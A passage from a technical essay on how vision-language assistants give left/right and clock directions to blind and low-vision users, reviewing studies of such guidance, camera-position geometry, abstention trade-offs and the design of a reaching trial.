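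Abstaining on failed conditions prevents 80 of the 96 errors, including all the confident egocentric ones, but the model also declines 120 questions it would have got right. Which conditions count as failed should also depend on W and A. At W = 2A, the threshold is 50% and the side view passes, so declining only the opposed view would reduce the total to 172A, less than under any of the three policies.

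The third policy can also use confidence to decline questions within the conditions that pass. If it also declined the 48 low-confidence questions in the shared view, it would prevent eight more errors but needlessly refuse 40 more questions. At W = 20A, the total loss would fall from 520A to 408A.

This policy depends on recognising the view, which is often difficult for models. If the system mistook ten of the opposed pictures for shared ones and the model answered them with its usual 40% accuracy, six more cooks would reach the wrong way, and the total penalty at W = 20A would rise from 520A to 630A. A tester should therefore measure the policy using the system's own estimate of the heading rather than the true heading.

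The mix of views also affects how often the model abstains. If only 200 of the 1,000 questions came from a shared view and the rest were split evenly between the other two, abstaining on failed conditions would still have by far the lowest total penalty at W = 20A. But the model would decline 800 questions, and few people would keep using an assistant that did that. Asking the cook to move the phone so that it shares their view would be more useful than refusing, because the model could then answer with 98% accuracy.

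## Testing instructions with the people who follow them

A model can answer every multiple-choice question about the cook's left and right correctly and still send the cook's hand the wrong way. The test only requires the model to pick an option, but in the kitchen the model also has to put the direction into words, and the cook has to interpret them as intended and then move. Suppose a model names the correct side 95% of the time and people interpret its wording as intended 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the first reach goes the right way 90.5% of the time, including the 0.25% of cases in which the two errors cancel out.

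Blind and low-vision people are the most important group to test with. Many already use vision-language models for everyday tasks, and they often can't check a direction by looking. A sighted cook who hears "to your right" but sees the salt on the left will ignore the instruction.

### Words that depend on the speaker

*Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared people with seven models on words whose meaning changes with the speaker. The pictures showed a boy and a girl on opposite sides of a table with four objects on it. The participant or model played one of the children and chose among four messages, so guessing would score 25%. In one task, the messages combined "I prefer" or "you prefer" with "mine" or "yours". In another, they ended with "this one" or "that one".

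| Words | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| "mine" or "yours" | 93% | 85.7% (Llama-4-Scout) |
| "this one" or "that one" | 83% | 70.2% (GPT-4o) |

Most models did about as well as people when they only had to name an object. Prompting the three strongest models to consider who was speaking and who owned the object brought them close to the human score on "mine" and "yours", but they stayed well below it on "this one" and "that one".

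The text helped the models by stating who was speaking and describing ownership or distance. Without the ownership hints, every model did much worse on "mine" and "yours". The study did not test left and right, and choosing a message is easier than writing one. But even people scored only 83%, choosing the wrong message about one time in six, so an assistant's wording needs care. If an assistant says "this one", the cook also may not know whether it means the one near the phone or the one near the cook.

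### Studies of guidance for blind and low-vision people

In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) asked eight blind or low-vision people to rate, but not follow, instructions that models had written for photographs of streets and rooms. A typical request was to enter a named shop. Six took part in a first round and four in a second, with two in both. The participants wanted a short overview followed by details, and preferred concrete directions and distances to general warnings about cars. They also preferred versions that a person had edited, even though they didn't know which those were.

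For a larger set, 25 sighted annotators compared the instructions with the photographs. For direction accuracy, they gave a response 5 if it had no wrong directions, 4 if it had one, and so on. Kim and colleagues found that models often got directions and distances wrong, yet the annotators rated most responses "entirely safe and actionable". The safety scale mainly concerned the type of action, such as whether the response told a blind person to "watch" something, so it is of little use for instructions that depend on direction. One response included "Turn left in the 1 o'clock direction", although 1 o'clock is to the right. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.58 for direction and 0.83 for safety.

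Another sample contradicts itself in the same way. Asked how to enter the first building on the left, a model wrote "Turn right slightly in the 9 o'clock direction". In clock directions, 12 is straight ahead, so 9 o'clock is a quarter turn to the left. Kim and colleagues label this response "before" and print an "after" version beside it. Models generated both versions, and the labels refer to a change in the prompt and format, not to correction by a person.

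The "after" version still contains the contradiction. It places the building at 11 o'clock and then tells the user to "Turn right in the 10 o'clock direction". The distances also conflict, because the building is supposedly 15 to 20 metres away but the route takes only 8 to 10 steps. The paper describes this version as much safer and more actionable. Its headings and numbered steps make it easier to follow, but a user who turns right will turn away from the building.

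*GuideDog* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of 22,084 pictures from walking videos, each with guidance. People checked the guidance for 2,106 of them. A program gave each detected object a direction between 10 and 2 o'clock based on its horizontal position in the picture. These directions are correct for the walker only if the camera points where the walker faces.

The clock labels may also exaggerate how far to turn. Each hour is 30°, so an object has to be at least 45° to one side before 2 o'clock is the nearest hour. In a picture that is 70° wide, nothing is more than 35° to one side, so the correct labels would be 11, 12 and 1.

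*GuideDog* also includes 818 questions about which objects are present and which of two is closer. GPT-4o scored 67.1% on the distance questions, where guessing would score 25%, but none of the questions test left and right. In a separate study, 14 people rated how well model-written guidance followed published advice for guiding blind people. GPT-4o had the highest average of the models, 3.90 out of 5. The raters judged the text, so an instruction could score well and still name the wrong side.

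In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind or low-vision people an app based on GPT-4o to use in their daily lives for two weeks. The participants submitted 551 diary entries and asked 626 questions about their photographs. The app answered incorrectly 22.2% of the time and abstained 10.8%. Participants nevertheless rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 4.13. Many errors were hard to notice, such as giving a medication dose as 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

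These percentages cover all kinds of questions, so they don't show how often the app reversed a direction. The abstention rate also doesn't show that the app recognised missing evidence. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues report that it sometimes declined to read out names and addresses but disclosed similar details to other participants. But the study shows that people can trust an assistant that is often wrong, so a trial can't rely on asking users whether the directions were good.

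### Tracing the object-reaching comparison

*From White Canes to Edge AI*, a November 2026 survey by Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people had to reach objects. They took 53 seconds on average with smart glasses that ran an object detector locally, compared with 126 seconds with Meta AI on Ray-Ban Meta glasses. According to the survey, Meta AI once sent a participant to search the wrong side of the room for about four minutes.

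The original paper is Singh, Bhanushali and colleagues (2026), *Assisting the blind to reach daily objects using smart glasses*. The survey mentions five participants, but not that they were blindfolded. Blindfolded people usually have much less practice than blind people at finding things by touch and sound, so the times may not apply to the intended users. Singh and colleagues also report that the glasses helped one blind user in a grocery-shopping scenario.

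Zandi and colleagues use the result to illustrate the difference between local and cloud systems, but the two pairs of glasses also differed in other ways. The faster pair played stereo tones that showed where the object was as the wearer's head moved, while Meta AI described the scene in conversation. The tones' continuous feedback could account for much of the difference in speed. The average time also doesn't show whether participants made mistakes along the way. A participant who sets off in the wrong direction and quickly turns back can finish sooner than one who moves slowly but correctly, even though the slower participant is safer if there is a hot pan on the counter.

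### Where the camera is

How a model should convert directions depends on where the user has put the camera.

| Camera | Usual heading difference | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Worn on the chest | near 0° | the strap slips |
| Built into glasses | near 0° for the head | the head turns and the hips don't |
| Rear camera of a hand-held phone | often small, but can be any angle | the user points the phone to one side |
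| Phone facing the user | near 180° | the phone stands at a corner of the counter |

Camera glasses suit instructions about where to look. If the wearer has turned their head 60° to the left to face the salt, the salt is in the middle of the picture, but "step forward" could send them past it because their body still faces ahead. A chest camera avoids this problem, although it can't show where the wearer is looking.

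When a user points a hand-held phone even slightly to one side, an object on the right of the picture can be on the user's left, or the reverse. Let θ be the angle in degrees between the direction the user's body faces and the direction the phone points, and let α be the object's angle from the middle of the picture, with both angles positive to the right. For a distant object, the direction from the body is θ + α. If the phone points 40° to the left and the salt is 20° to the right of the middle of the picture, θ + α = −40 + 20 = −20, so the salt is 20° to the user's left.

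A model can mix up left and right for nearby objects even when the phone and the user's body face the same way. If someone holds a phone 40 cm to their right and a cup is 20 cm to their right, the cup appears on the left of the picture. The user's body is usually out of view, so the model can't see that the phone is off to one side. It could ask the user to hold the phone against the middle of their chest before it gives a direction.

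When a phone faces the user, the model can see the user's body but has to account for a large difference between the camera's heading and the user's, and possibly for mirrored video. A trial with smart glasses is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model would coach someone from a phone on a shelf.

### Alternatives to a bare left or right

Several kinds of instruction avoid a bare "left" or "right", but no published trial appears to compare these alternatives with the bare terms in directions from a vision-language model. The evidence for each alternative is indirect.

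Naming a landmark, as in "next to the kettle", works from any viewpoint. It fails if there are two kettles or the user doesn't know where the kettle is, and a colour doesn't help someone who can't see it. A landmark can also be dangerous to search for by touch. The robot-control prompt in *VoLo* relies on landmarks. This shows that the method is practical for a robot, but it doesn't show that landmarks would help a blind cook find the salt sooner.

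An object in the user's hand is a better landmark for instructions about the body. "Lift the hand that is holding the spoon" is correct whichever hand that is, and it stays correct in mirrored video, which flips the hand and the spoon together. The model only has to see which hand holds the spoon. "Reach toward the spoon side" is riskier, because if the user's arm crosses their body, the spoon is on the opposite side from that arm's shoulder.

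Clock directions are more precise than left and right, and the blind and low-vision people in Kim and colleagues' study asked for concrete directions. But a clock direction depends on whose viewpoint sets 12 o'clock. If the cook faces the camera, an object at 2 o'clock in the camera frame is at 8 o'clock for the cook, because a half turn adds six hours. Swapping only left and right would give 10 o'clock, which is on the correct side but in front of the cook instead of behind. The clock also turns with the user, so each step of a route needs a new clock direction.

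Some errors can be detected when an instruction gives both a side and a clock hour. A simple program could reject any instruction that pairs "right" with 7 to 11 o'clock or "left" with 1 to 5 o'clock, and would have caught both versions of the building example. It would miss "turn left toward 10 o'clock" when the building is on the right, because the side and hour agree with each other.

*Efficacy of electronic travel aids for the blind and visually impaired* describes a task that nearly compares the two styles. Participants used a wearable device to search for a person in a room. In one version, Gemini gave descriptions such as "slightly to your left, a few steps away". The other gave a clock direction and a distance, followed by a beep that seemed to come from the person's position. Because the beep continued during the search, a difference between the versions could not be attributed to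 the clock direction alone.

When the camera faces the user, the model can first ask them to raise their left hand, as it might to check for mirrored video. The check fails if they raise the wrong hand or turn around afterwards. It shows which side is their left but not exactly which way they are facing, so the model could still misjudge an object that is almost straight ahead of them. A blind user may not know whether their hand is in view, and a cook may have both hands full. The case for this method rests on geometry rather than a trial.

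Asking for another view can supply missing evidence, but a request such as "Move the phone left" has the same ambiguity as the instruction it is meant to improve. "Hold the phone against your chest" is safer because it doesn't use left or right. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues note that blurry and poorly lit photographs are common among blind users, so the new view may be no better. Even a good view may not be enough, as the SpatialUncertain experiments showed.

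### Designing the trial

The main outcome should be the direction of the participant's first movement. The participant sits at a table with one hand on a central mark. The experimenter places a soft object to one side, and the participant hears one instruction. The first movement counts once the hand has gone 5 cm to either side. Motion tracking or an overhead camera can record it, and people who haven't heard the instruction should score it. They should put waiting or asking a question in a separate category.

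Scoring the instruction separately from the movement shows where an error came from.

| Instruction | First movement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | the instruction worked |
| correct | wrong way | the person used another frame or confused left and right |
| wrong | wrong way | the model reversed the direction |
| wrong | correct | the person misread or ignored the instruction, or guessed |

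After the first movement, the experimenters should count every movement away from the object and every correction, and note whether the participant or the guide made each correction. They should also record whether the participant reached the object and how long it took.

Each participant should try several kinds of wording in random order, with the object on the left and right equally often. The experimenters should move the object between trials so participants can't rely on memory. For instructions about stepping or lifting a limb, they should use the first step or the first limb to move in place of the reach. Most participants should be blind or have low vision, and some should be new to these tools, because everyone in the diary study was experienced with them.

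Every participant should also work with a human guide, who sees the same video with the same delay and can only speak. Services such as Be My Eyes and Aira already connect blind people with sighted assistants this way. The guide should be free to ask questions, since remote assistants often asked users for context in research cited by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues. Comparing the number of questions from the guide and the model would show whether the model asks too many or too few.

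A third condition would use instructions that the experimenters know are correct because they measured the object's position. Any wrong first movement would then come from the wording or the participant, not from a mistake about the scene. *Helping Blind People Grasp* shows how to compare ways of delivering commands. Its two blind participants reached objects by following either spoken commands or vibrations from a bracelet, and they were faster with speech.

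The setting has to be safe even if every instruction is wrong, with padded edges, no heat, blades or traffic, and a helper who can stop the trial at any moment. With participants' consent, the experimenters could include a few deliberately wrong directions there to find out how often people notice them. They should not move on to a working kitchen until they have results from this safer setting.

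When errors are rare, detecting a difference between guides takes many reaches. Suppose 10% of first movements go the wrong way with the model and 2% with the human guide. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs about 140 reaches with each guide if the reaches are independent. Reaches by the same person are not fully independent, so seven reaches by each of 20 people are more informative than 28 by each of five.
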